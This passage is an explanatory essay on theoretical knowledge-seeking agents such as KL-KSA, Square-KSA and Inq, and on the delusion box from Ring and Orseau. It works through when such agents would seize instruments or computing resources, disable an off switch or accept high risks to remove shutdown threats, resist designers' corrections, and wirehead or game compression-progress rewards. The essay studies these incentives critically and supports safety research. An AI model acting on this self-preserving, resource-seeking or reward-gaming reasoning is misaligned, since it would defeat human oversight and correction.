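Aslanides tested all three agents in AIXIjs, a program that runs simplified versions of AIXI and its relatives in a web browser. The world is a maze on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stands still, and it observes which of the four adjacent tiles are walls. One tile contains a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with 75% probability whenever the agent is on it. Apart from these rewards, the dispenser looks like any empty tile. The knowledge seekers don't value the reward itself, but they observe it, so its randomness makes the dispenser a source of noise to them.

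The simplified agents typically chose each move by simulating 600 possible futures, six steps deep. Aslanides gave them one of two sets of hypotheses. In the narrow set, the agent knows the whole maze except for the position of the dispenser. In the broad set, it is unsure about every tile separately, and finding a dispenser on one tile tells it nothing about the others. He then measured the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps. These are the averages over 50 runs, with standard deviations:

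| Agent | Narrow hypotheses | Broad hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.93 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

With the narrow hypotheses, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn. It still can't predict whether the dispenser will give a reward, which gives Shannon-KSA about 0.81 bits per step. This is the only unpredictability left, so both entropy seekers stay on that tile permanently. KL-KSA gains nothing from any action, so it moves at random and reaches a few more tiles. Its lead of about 11 points in this column comes at least partly from this random movement, so it is weak evidence that KL-KSA explores better.

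The broad hypotheses give a fairer comparison, because unvisited tiles remain uncertain after the agent finds the dispenser. KL-KSA visited over 90% of the maze in the first 100 steps. Shannon-KSA did worse than Square-KSA, but Aslanides suspects that the planning method was responsible. The planner has to assume a maximum utility, but Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper bound. If the assumed maximum is too low, the agent pursues extremely improbable events, and if it is too high, the agent plans badly.

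In another experiment, Aslanides put a noisy tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile produced random observations from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stopped exploring to watch the tile, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally. Aslanides designed this world to make the entropy-seeking agents fail, so it shows only that they can fail in this way. The dispenser results are more informative because the agents there settled beside an ordinary feature of the maze.

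One result is a reason not to rely too much on the exact figures. With the narrow hypotheses, both entropy seekers collected more reward on average than a reward maximizer. Part of the explanation is that the maze's only source of noise was also its only source of reward, so an agent seeking only noise can look as if it is seeking reward. But a reward maximizer with the same hypotheses should still have done at least as well, and Aslanides couldn't explain why it didn't. He considered a bug in the planner but thought it implausible.

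### How much noise an entropy seeker would want

An entropy seeker that has found a good source of noise may have little use for anything else. In the formal models, the agent has a fixed set of possible observations. If it can take in eight bits per step, eight random bits are the most surprising thing it could observe, and no amount of money or matter would improve on that. It would still have a reason to keep its noise source running, but making noise takes few resources, so the agent could do without almost everything people own.

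This changes if the agent can add sensors. With a second screen and a second camera, it would observe 16 random bits per step. Shannon-KSA's score would double, and each further random bit would add another 1. Cameras and sources of noise are therefore resources that this agent always benefits from having more of. If there is no limit to how many it can get, there may be no best plan, since for every plan there is another that ends with more noise.

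Square-KSA's utility can't rise above zero, so its appetite fades quickly. Suppose that each agent scores every observation separately, already has an 8-bit screen, and could fight somebody for a 16-bit one. If it loses, it will look at a blank wall for the rest of its life. Let q be its chance of losing. Shannon-KSA should fight if

16 × (1 − q) > 8

which means that it accepts any risk below 50%. Square-KSA should fight if

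−(1 − q)/65,536 − q > −1/256

so q has to be below 1/257, or about 0.4%. The two agents make the same choice between a screen and a yes-or-no test, but they differ greatly in how much they would risk for a bigger screen.

If the utility depends on the probability of the whole history, Square-KSA is even easier to satisfy. After ten screens of eight random bits, its history has a probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁰. That probability can only fall as the history grows, so the agent's utility stays within 2⁻⁸⁰ of its maximum whatever happens next. It therefore has almost nothing to gain from further resources.

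The AIXIjs agents stayed beside their source of noise, but they had no way to build another dispenser or expand what they could sense. Their behaviour therefore suggests that an entropy seeker will stop exploring when it finds enough noise, but it doesn't show that such an agent would leave resources alone if it could use them to make more noise.

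## An agent that maximizes information gain, and when it would invest in resources

Orseau et al. designed the agent KL-KSA for worlds with real randomness. It seeks only information about which world it is in. This is close to wanting to understand the world in the ordinary sense, so KL-KSA is a good test of whether that goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources.

### How KL-KSA values a plan

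KL-KSA chooses between policies. A policy is a complete plan, which specifies an action for every history the agent might have. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the value of a policy in a formula that one can simplify to

V(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) Σ_e ν(e | π) · log₂ [ ν(e | π) / ξ(e | π) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the policy.
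- e is one possible sequence of observations from now until the last step of the agent's lifetime.
- ν (the Greek letter nu) is one of the agent's hypotheses about the world, and w(ν) is its current weight, after everything the agent has seen so far.
- ν(e | π) is the probability that ν gives to e if the agent follows π.
- ξ(e | π) is the agent's own overall prediction, which is the average of ν(e | π) over all the hypotheses, weighted by w(ν).

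By Bayes' rule, observing e multiplies the weight of ν by ν(e | π)/ξ(e | π). The logarithm measures this change in doublings, so a hypothesis contributes 1 bit if its weight doubles and −1 bit if its weight halves.

For two equally likely hypotheses, A and B, and a test that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives the familiar 0.531 bits. If A is true, a correct reading multiplies its weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the average is

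0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.531

The calculation for B gives the same number. KL-KSA can invest because e runs to the end of the agent's lifetime, so a plan can score well even if its first steps teach the agent nothing.

### Noise, untaken actions and traps

The formula shows why KL-KSA ignores noise. If every hypothesis gives each pattern on the screen of eight random bits a probability of 1/256, the agent's overall prediction is also 1/256. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the agent gains no information from the screen.

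KL-KSA may still study something random for a while. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 90% of the time, the first toss gives, on average, about 0.147 bits of information about which it is. Later tosses give less on average, and all of them together can't give more than 1 bit. Similarly, an agent that suspects a detuned television is broadcasting a code has a reason to watch it until the suspicion fades.

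Orseau et al. also proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter point out that an ordinary Bayesian agent generally doesn't, even with an excellent prior. It learns how well its own policy works but can stay wrong about the alternatives forever because it never tries them.

A later proof helps explain why KL-KSA does better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, study the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, which seeks reward but sometimes explores as KL-KSA would. Their proof uses a result from Orseau et al. that a plan's expected information gain equals the average gap between what each hypothesis predicts for that plan and what the agent predicts. So if even the most informative plan is expected to yield almost no information, the agent has almost no doubt about where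 any plan would lead.

This would be of little use if the agent could become confident of something false, but Cohen and colleagues show that, with probability 1, the weight it gives the true hypothesis never approaches zero. Suppose that weight stays above 1/8 and the best plan is expected to yield only 0.001 bits of information. Then, for every plan the agent could start now, the KL divergence between the truth and its predictions up to its horizon is below 0.008 bits. The bound doesn't cover what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in the past.

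The 2013 paper's other main result is that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Once the agent has recognised a trap, it can learn nothing more there, so if it falls in, it loses everything it could have learned elsewhere. For example, suppose the agent could learn 10 bits in its laboratory, and a door leads to a trap with probability ½ and to an empty room otherwise. Opening the door gives the agent 1 bit, because it learns which is there. The agent expects 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits if it opens the door first, and 11 if it finishes in the laboratory first. It therefore leaves the door until last, but it does open it eventually, so thorough exploration can still end with the agent trapped.

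KL-KSA can only avoid traps that it has some reason to expect. The value of a plan depends on the agent's current weights, so an agent that gives a trap almost no weight will walk into it.

Orseau et al. also report that KL-KSA behaved as they expected in a variety of toy experiments. Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified Inq in mazes of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 tiles. In the larger mazes it did better than Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts as if it were true. They say this is probably because Inq always has an incentive to visit unseen tiles, whereas the Thompson sampling agent moves at random when its sampled hypothesis places the reward too far away to plan for. These experiments test how well the agents explore, but mazes of this kind contain nothing to build and no other agents to take resources from.

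### When a better instrument is worth building

These theorems establish what KL-KSA learns, but they don't cover what resources it would build or take in order to learn it. The value function does imply a good deal about this, as a simple example shows. The example is an illustration, not a result from the literature.

An agent has an instrument that yields 1 bit of information per step. It could instead spend 20 steps building a better one, learn nothing during that time, and then get 10 bits per step. If there is plenty to learn and the agent has m steps left, building is better when

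10 × (m − 20) > m

which is true when m is greater than 22.2. With 22 steps left, the agent would get 20 bits by building and 22 by carrying on. With 23 steps left, it would get 30 by building and 23 by carrying on. An agent with 1,000 steps left would get 9,800 bits instead of 1,000.

Unlike an agent that wants money or paperclips, KL-KSA may have only a limited use for resources, because the world may contain only so much that it doesn't know. If there are 1,000 bits to learn and the agent has 1,000 steps, it collects them all by the last step with the old instrument, or by step 120 with the new one. Under the formula, learning sooner is worth no more than learning later, so the agent is indifferent between building the new instrument and keeping the old one.

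The agent's decision therefore depends on whether it can learn everything in time with what it already has. If it had only 500 steps, it would collect half of the information with the old instrument but still collect all of it with the new one, so it would build the new one.

The example is simpler than real research, where easy discoveries tend to come first and each further bit takes more work. In the example, the agent builds the new instrument, but the arithmetic would be the same if it spent the 20 steps breaking into someone else's observatory, because the value function has no term for who owns the instrument or who else needs it.

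### The risk that something stops the agent

The indifference depends on the agent being sure that it will last for 1,000 steps. Now add a 1% chance at every step that something stops it for good. Its chance of lasting the full 1,000 steps is then about 1 in 23,000, so the slow plan will almost certainly remain unfinished. The expected number of bits from each plan is

keep the old instrument: Σ 0.99ᵏ ≈ 99, for k from 1 to 1,000

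build the new one: Σ 10 × 0.99ᵏ ≈ 513, for k from 21 to 120

The agent now has a strong reason to build, even though the amount to learn hasn't changed.

| Situation | Bits if it keeps the old instrument | Bits if it builds the new one |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on what there is to learn, 22 steps | 22 | 20 |
| No limit, 23 steps | 23 | 30 |
| 1,000 bits to learn, 500 steps | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 bits to learn, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
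| 1,000 bits to learn, 1,000 steps, 1% risk per step | 99 | 513 |

Removing the risk would be worth even more than building the instrument. It would raise the expected information for an agent that builds from 513 bits to 1,000, a gain of 487, and an agent that kept the old instrument would gain 901 bits.

One can also work out what the agent would give up for this safety. It would do better to spend up to 66 steps removing the risk before it built anything than to leave the risk alone. If it could remove the risk at once, but the attempt might itself end the agent, it should accept any chance of failure below about 48.7%. This motive doesn't depend on whether the danger is a failing battery or a person with an off switch. For KL-KSA, permanent shutdown is just another trap, since the agent learns nothing afterwards. (What counts as survival is less clear when people can alter the agent's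 code.)

However, the agent should keep the old instrument if building the new one would alarm its supervisors enough to raise the risk from 1% to 5% per step. Building would then yield only about 68 bits, compared with 99 from the old instrument. If the risk rose only to 4%, the agent should still build, because it would expect about 104 bits. Attentive supervision can therefore give a knowledge seeker a reason not to expand, as long as the agent can't remove the supervision.

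### Discounting and half-hearted curiosity

Some agents discount, meaning they give later results less weight. Giving each step's information 0.99 times the weight of the previous step's has the same effect on the sums above as a 1% risk per step. An agent that discounts this way would prefer the new instrument even if it were in no danger, because it values getting its 1,000 bits soon.

Steeper discounting has the opposite effect. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares more about the present than the future has less reason to invest in exploration, and the same is true of investment in instruments. Even if there is no limit to what the agent could learn, the new instrument is worth building only if

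10 × γ²⁰ > 1

where γ is the factor for each step. The agent won't build if γ is below about 0.891.

Steep discounting also weakens the motive to survive. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the old instrument is worth 1 bit in total, and removing a 1% risk of shutdown adds only 0.02 bits. A designer could use steep discounting to make a knowledge seeker less interested in power, but the agent would then be a poor scientist, because it would also neglect any experiment that takes a while to set up.

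An agent can often reduce the danger it faces, but it generally has no reason to change its discount factor, because that is part of its goal.

Inq's design suggests another way to discourage long investments. At every step, Inq decides at random whether to follow an exploratory plan, called an expedition. The probability of following an expedition of m steps is at most 1/(m²(m + 1)), and Inq never commits to finishing one. Only expeditions of at least 23 steps would make the new instrument worthwhile. The probabilities of all of these add up to at most a 1 in 23 chance that curiosity leads Inq to take the first building step, and it then has to choose to continue at each of the other 19. Cohen and colleagues designed Inq this way because an agent locked into long expeditions would keep losing reward. These limits apply only to Inq's curiosity, so its desire for reward could still lead it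 to build things.

### Why curiosity can run out

The limit of 1,000 bits in the example wasn't arbitrary. For many agents, the mathematics guarantees a limit of this kind.

An agent can't expect to remove more uncertainty than it has, so its expected information gain from any plan, even one that lasts its whole lifetime, can't exceed the entropy of its current weights over hypotheses. An agent with four hypotheses, weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, has an entropy of 1.75 bits, so it can't expect to learn more than that, whatever it builds.

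The bound applies to the average gain the agent expects at the start, so the actual gain can exceed it. If one of the hypotheses with a weight of 1/8 is true and the agent becomes sure of it, the agent will have learned 3 bits. In the true world, the expected total of the agent's step-by-step gains is still at most the entropy divided by the true hypothesis's initial weight. If this limit is finite, the gains must eventually shrink toward zero.

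Cohen and colleagues use this to show that Inq's probability of exploring falls to zero in the long run, because that probability is tied to the information Inq expects to gain and there is only a finite amount to gain. Leike and Hutter describe an older agent, BayesExp, which explores only when the best exploratory plan is expected to yield more information than some threshold. Exploration also becomes a vanishing share of what BayesExp does, even though the threshold gradually falls to zero.

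As the agent learns, it has less reason to gather resources. Suppose the agent with the 1% risk has only 40 bits left to learn. Building the new instrument would now yield about 32 expected bits, while using the old one would yield 33. With 10 bits left, the old instrument yields about 9.5, so removing the risk of shutdown would add only about half a bit. The agent would then gamble on removing that risk only if the chance of failure were below about 5%, compared with 48.7% when it had 1,000 bits left to learn.

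This decline is called satiation, and it is the main difference between KL-KSA and agents that always want more of something. It has two weaknesses as a safeguard. First, the agent will usually have some doubt left, and if acquiring resources has no downside for it, it will acquire them to gain even a millionth of a bit of information. Second, the agent wants resources most when it knows least, so it may acquire them long before it is satiated, and it then has no particular reason to return them.

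### Priors with infinite entropy

The bound is useful only if the prior has finite entropy. The prior most often used in this field, AIXI's, gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of the hypothesis's shortest program. These weights have a finite sum, but their entropy can be infinite.

To see how, suppose the group of all hypotheses of length L has a total weight of 0.61/L². These totals add up to about 1 over all lengths. Each hypothesis in the group has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so singling it out takes L bits, and the group adds L × 0.61/L² = 0.61/L bits to the entropy. As L increases, the sum of these contributions grows without limit, though very slowly, reaching about 4.6 bits at a length of a thousand and 8.8 at a million. In the standard prior, the group totals fall off no faster than 1/L², apart from a constant factor.

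An agent with such a prior expects that it can learn an infinite amount. If it doesn't discount and lives forever, it may rate many plans as infinitely good and then be unable to choose between them. Leike notes that the value of information converges if the agent discounts or if its prior has finite entropy.

Cohen and colleagues change the prior by giving each hypothesis a weight proportional to 2 to the power −K(1 + ε), where ε is any number above zero. They credit Orseau et al. with the proof that the entropy is then finite. If ε is 0.01, the change divides the weight of a 1,000-bit hypothesis by about a thousand and that of a 10,000-bit hypothesis by about 10³⁰, so long hypotheses no longer contribute enough to make the sum infinite.

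But the adjustment changes only what the agent expects, not how complicated the world is. An agent whose prior strongly favours simple worlds may at first expect to learn very little, and then find itself in a world that takes an enormous number of bits to describe.

### Whether an enormous bound limits anything

A limit on the information available to an agent may be too large to affect any of the agent's decisions. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Specifying their exact state would take roughly 35 bits per molecule, or nearly 10²⁴ bits in all. An agent that learned 10 bits per step and took a million steps per second would need almost three billion years to learn it all. If the agent looks 1,000 steps ahead, it has the same reason to build a better instrument as it would if the air held infinite information.

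Suppose the agent can keep improving its instrument, and each further 20 steps of building multiplies the yield by ten. If there is no limit on what it can learn and nothing threatens it, it should spend the first 980 of its 1,000 steps building and the last 20 observing. If there are 10²⁴ bits to learn, it can stop after 22 improvements, but this is hardly reassuring, because by then its instrument collects 10²² times as much as the original.

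A small bound makes a much bigger difference. With 1,000 bits to learn and a 1% risk per step, a second improvement raises the expected total from 513 bits to about 633. The agent stops after two improvements, because a third would take so long to build that the expected total would fall to about 542.

How much information KL-KSA seeks therefore depends heavily on its hypotheses. If they all treat the motion of the molecules as random, the agent learns nothing from the molecules' exact positions and ignores them. Learning those positions would give it 10²⁴ bits if it had a separate hypothesis for every possible arrangement. A designer could instead give the agent 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the laws of nature and none about particular arrangements. The agent would then have exactly 10 bits to learn, although it might still seek a particle accelerator to learn them.

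The theorems assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, but restricting the hypotheses can exclude the true one. The agent may then settle on a wrong hypothesis, or keep switching between wrong ones and count every switch as information gained.

### What computation is worth to a knowledge seeker

The ideal KL-KSA could use instruments but would gain nothing from more processors, because it already works out everything that follows from its observations. Real agents can't do this, but Leike and Hutter proved that, for any margin of error, an anytime algorithm can find a policy whose value is within that margin of the best. An anytime algorithm gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. The answer is good if the algorithm has run for long enough, but in general nobody can tell how long that is. An agent that plans this way could always hope that more computation would lead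 to a better experiment, so it is in a similar position to the machine that can never be quite sure of its proof.

More often, a real agent can't process all the data it collects. Suppose the new instrument still produces 10 bits per step, but the agent's computer can interpret only 2. The agent then gains more information by building the instrument only if its horizon is longer than 40 steps, because only then does 2 × (m − 20) exceed m. If another 20 steps of work would get it enough processors to interpret all 10 bits, it should acquire both the instrument and the processors once its horizon exceeds 45 steps.

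The effect is even stronger if the designers measure knowledge by the weights that the agent has actually computed. If an agent has a thousand photographs it has never analysed, analysing them changes its weights without any new observation, so computation itself becomes a source of information. The same happens when the agent works out that one of its hypotheses contradicts something it saw last year. In both cases it is reducing logical ignorance, which the ideal agent doesn't have.

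An imperfect learner can also forget. If the designers reward every change in its beliefs, measured by the KL divergence, it gets more reward each time it learns a fact, forgets it and learns it again. If they reward the decrease in the entropy of its beliefs instead, forgetting a fact cancels the reward for learning it, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the cycle. For an ideal agent the two measures agree on average, so the choice between them matters only if the agent makes mistakes.

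Practical systems have used approximate versions of information gain for years, usually as a bonus on top of some other reward. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) later proved, in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that such bonuses converge to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment works and what it rewards. They say earlier practical methods lacked this kind of analysis. One of these methods, VIME, used a neural network to estimate how much a single step would teach the agent.

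The paper discusses several ways to approximate the information gain with a manageable amount of computation. One is a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task. If the networks' predictions of what will happen next differ, the agent probably has something to learn, but if they all predict the same random spread of outcomes, it is probably looking at noise. In tests on tasks with rare rewards and on purely exploratory tasks, the paper's method of planning with these estimates as bonuses did substantially better than the alternatives tested.

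This is good evidence that satiation isn't limited to agents with infinite computing power. But the proof concerns the information gain of a Bayesian model, which a real system can only estimate. If the networks in an ensemble keep disagreeing about something random, the estimated bonus won't vanish when it should. More networks may improve the estimate, which would give the agent another use for processors.

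These systems also still have a goal after the bonus fades. Caron and colleagues want it to fade so that the agent ends up pursuing its original task undistorted. The agent then goes back to seeking reward, and it may try to gather resources for that.

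## Whether a knowledge seeker would deceive itself or defend itself

The agents described so far do not tamper with their observations. A real agent could, for example by taping a photograph over its camera or editing the file that stores its sensor readings. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out which kinds of agent would do this. They then let the world rewrite the agents' code, which an agent might then try to protect.

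Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and the reasoning behind them "arguments", because most of it is less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also points out that the arguments look formal but aren't complete proofs.

### The delusion box

The delusion box is an imaginary device that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The box runs the program on the real observation from the world, and the agent sees only the result. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure that the box exists as their argument requires.

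A reward seeker receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let p be P(DB), the agent's probability that there is a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. The two options are then worth, per step:

using the box: at least p × 1

not using it: at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1

Using the box is better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that earns 0.5 on average will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure.

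These thresholds are upper limits, because the calculation is biased against trying the box. It assumes that the agent gets nothing if it tries a box that isn't there, and gets a perfect reward if there is no box and it doesn't try. Suppose instead that the agent earns 0.5 per step either way, looks 100 steps ahead, and loses only one step's reward if the box doesn't exist. Trying the box is then worthwhile even if the probability that it exists is only 1%.

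This behaviour is called wireheading, after an experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) regards the delusion box as a precise analogy to wireheading for agents that seek reward, but only a natural extrapolation of it for agents that don't.

A goal seeker gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of getting there. Suppose that reaching the goal honestly takes 20 steps, but the box could produce the right observations in 3. Faking them is better if

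p × 2⁻³ > 2⁻²⁰

so even a 1 in 131,000 chance that the box exists is enough.

A machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis could deceive itself if its goal is to see a proof checker display "accepted". It can make the checker display the word, and then it needs neither a proof nor the computers to find one. Faking the message wouldn't help a machine whose goal is to *know* a proof, because it would know that it wrote the message itself.

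### Why predictors blind themselves

The prediction seeker gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight of its hypotheses, so it makes roughly −log₂ of the truth's initial weight in mistakes before it settles on the truth. Suppose the worlds containing a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/8, while the one true world, in all its detail, has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent needs only about three mistakes to become convinced that there is some box, but might make a thousand while learning exactly how the world works.

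The predictor discovers the box long before it understands the world. It can then have the box show the same symbol forever, so it never makes another wrong prediction. It has to replace everything it sees, because it might predict a real observation wrongly, whereas the reward seeker can fake its reward and still see everything else.

A predictor could make its predictions perfect without a delusion box. Orseau later remarked that an agent that only wanted to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap where it would see the same thing whatever it did.

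### Why the knowledge seeker leaves the box alone

The knowledge seeker in the 2011 paper, Square-KSA, tries to rule out as many hypotheses as it can. The box helps little with this, because the agent wrote the box's program and every world with a box would show it the same output. With the same weights as before, the agent can learn from the output that it is in one of those worlds, which gives it 3 bits. After that, watching the box rules out nothing more, while looking at the real world could eventually bring the total to 1,000 bits.

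Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge seeker won't use the box consistently, though it may well try it to find out how it works. Their argument covers an agent that already knows which world is the true one and chooses the observations that would eliminate the others. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave much the same way, but don't prove it.

The argument also holds only if the agent can predict what its program will produce. If the box could use a source of true randomness, the agent would again be drawn to noise, and Orseau acknowledged that this could also be called self-delusion.

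### When the world can rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the world, where both the agent and its surroundings can change the code. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the world runs the current version. As a baseline for the other agents, they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 for each step on which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

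A survival agent can become too cautious to learn. Suppose a button deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent has learned this well enough, it will never press the button again, even if the button later becomes harmless or useful.

With a delusion box, the reward seeker becomes a survival agent. As long as its code is intact, it can use the box to give itself the maximum reward at every step. If something replaces the code with a program that doesn't do this, the reward stops. The agent's reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Ring and Orseau show this for a simple case with one possible replacement program and a reward seeker that already knows how its world works. They think the result holds more generally.

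The goal seeker and the predictor both have to hide the real world from themselves to use the box, but they may need to see it to stay safe. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal seeker might first find or create a safe place by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The predictor has a worse problem, because it may make mistakes whenever it looks at the world to check for danger.

The knowledge seeker also has to prevent changes to its code to keep choosing its actions intelligently. But according to Statement 7 in the paper, it can't be reduced to a survival agent. The argument uses a simpler agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. This agent would be equivalent to the survival agent only if it were surprised whenever its code is intact and never otherwise. Ring and Orseau assume that a modified agent sees only predictable observations,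 so only an intact agent can be surprised. But an intact agent in a predictable environment isn't surprised either, so the two agents aren't equivalent.

Survival is necessary for a knowledge seeker but isn't sufficient. If it can choose between a sealed bunker, where it will be safe forever but learn nothing, and an observatory with some risk of destruction, it will choose the observatory as long as the risk isn't too high, while a survival agent will choose the bunker. Ring and Orseau say the threat of death makes the knowledge seeker "somewhat more timorous".

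### What Statement 7 implies about an off switch

Statement 7 concerns why a knowledge seeker protects itself, so it isn't evidence that the agent would let people switch it off. An agent that wants to survive in order to learn can resist shutdown as strongly as one that just wants to survive. If disabling its off switch is easy and carries no risk, either agent has a reason to do it.

The survival agent will give up any amount of knowledge for a little more safety, whereas a knowledge seeker weighs the knowledge it would give up against what it could still learn.

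The survival agent opposes every change to its code, including improvements. The knowledge seeker's utility depends on the history of observations, regardless of which program chose the actions that led to them. It therefore has no reason to resist a rewrite that would make it a better investigator, and might even welcome one. But it does have a reason to resist the kind of correction its designers are most likely to want. If they noticed that its experiments were hurting people and wanted to rewrite it to care about that, the new version would turn down some informative experiments, which would make it worse by the old version's standard.

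Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable basis for artificial general intelligence, because only this agent "behaves completely as expected". They mean that it pursues its utility in the real world instead of faking it. This is reasonable to want from a design, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe, since none of the four utility functions refers to people. Self-delusion makes an agent less dangerous to people in one respect, because an agent satisfied by its delusion box needs little from the world except protection. It could still do people great harm if it decides to protect itself by eliminating threats. Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge seeker as "interested in every part of its environment", which includes the people in it.

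### Whether knowledge can be faked

Orseau explained the difference between the agents more boldly in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". The agent can't put new knowledge into the world for itself to find, because it already knows what it would be putting there. He added that knowledge seeking may be the only non-trivial goal with this property, although he wasn't completely sure.

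Hibbard's paper gives some reason to doubt that the knowledge seeker is the only agent that would avoid deluding itself. He proposes that an agent should learn a model of the world and calculate its utility from that model instead of from its observations. For example, he can't see his dogs, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants them to be well. A convincing film of happy dogs wouldn't change what he believes about the real ones. Hibbard shows only by example that such agents avoid self-delusion, and the designer has to know enough about the world to specify what the agent should look for in its model. But the proposal isn't limited to agents whose goal is knowledge.

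Orseau's main claim depends on the premise that the agent already knows what it would be putting into the world. This is nearly true of an ideal agent, which can work out everything its own program will do, but it isn't true of an agent with limited computation, which can start a process without being able to foresee the result.

An agent can gain real knowledge in this way. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength using only the rules of its games and no human data. Its skill seems real, even though everything it learned follows from those rules. The more serious problem is that a limited agent can also hide something trivial from itself and then earn a reward for finding it.

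### A gigabyte of encrypted zeros

The classic example of this problem is an objection to a goal proposed by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores its whole history and keeps looking for shorter programs that reproduce it. When it finds a better program, its reward is the number of bits saved:

reward = C(old program, history) − C(new program, history)

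where C is the number of bits that the agent needs to store its history using that program. Newton's law of gravity earns a large reward, because one short formula replaces many separate records of falling objects. A dark room earns nothing because its history is already as short as it can be, and a screen of white noise earns nothing because its history can't get any shorter. The reward therefore avoids the noise problem of Orseau's first agents.

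Schmidhuber spoke about this principle at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where a reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live. Yudkowsky recalls his objection from the audience in a later talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He agreed that science helps an agent compress its observations, but said that the agent would do much better to build a machine that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. It could work as follows:

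1. The machine picks a random 256-bit key and keeps it hidden.
2. It encrypts a gigabyte of zeros and shows the agent the result, which looks like noise.
3. It shows the agent the key.
4. The agent replaces the stored gigabyte with a short program that encrypts a gigabyte of zeros using that key.

A gigabyte is 8 billion bits. The short program needs the 256 bits of the key and perhaps a few thousand more for the encryption method, so the agent saves almost 8 billion bits. But it has learned only the key, which is at most 256 bits of information about the world, so the reward is about 31 million times larger than the amount it learned.

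The trick works even if the agent knows from the start that the data consists of encrypted zeros, because without the key it still has to store every bit. It also keeps working when repeated, because a new key makes the next gigabyte incompressible again. No other activity could earn the agent much more reward, since an agent can never save more bits than it has observed and the machine lets it save nearly all of them.

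*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a similar objection that Steve Rayhawk came up with in 2009. In Rayhawk's version, a pseudorandom number generator turns a seed of n random bits into 2n bits that look random, and the agent then reads the seed. This saves about n bits, and n can be as large as one likes.

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber treats curiosity as a useful addition to external rewards, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that it might be harmful. Yudkowsky describes him as having offered something stronger, the one utility function that a general AI would need. The difference matters because a large enough external reward could keep an agent away from the encryption machine, while an agent with no goal but curiosity would have no reason to stay away.

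### Which measures of knowledge the trick defeats

The trick exploits the difference between what the agent has learned and what that knowledge saves it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, compare several measures of learning and find that they overlap a good deal, but that none completely covers any other. The encrypted gigabyte shows how far apart they can be. In the table, the agent already knows how the machine works and lacks only the key:

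| What the agent seeks | Value with unlimited computation | Value with limited computation |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | about 256 bits | about 8 billion bits |
| Information about which key the machine picked | at most 256 bits | at most 256 bits |
| Compression progress when it sees the key | almost none | almost 8 billion bits |

An agent with unlimited computation can work out the key from the beginning of the encrypted data, and after that the rest of the data doesn't surprise it. It can also store the gigabyte as a short program before seeing the key, so learning the key saves almost no space. The trick therefore defeats none of these goals in an ideal agent.

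Limited computation leaves both the surprise seeker and the compressor vulnerable to self-deception. The surprise seeker doesn't need the key, because the encrypted data alone is as unpredictable to it as a noisy television. An agent that seeks only accurate predictions would watch the unencrypted zeros. One that seeks *improvements* in its predictions would want the machine, because the key lets it go from guessing each stored bit to being certain of it.

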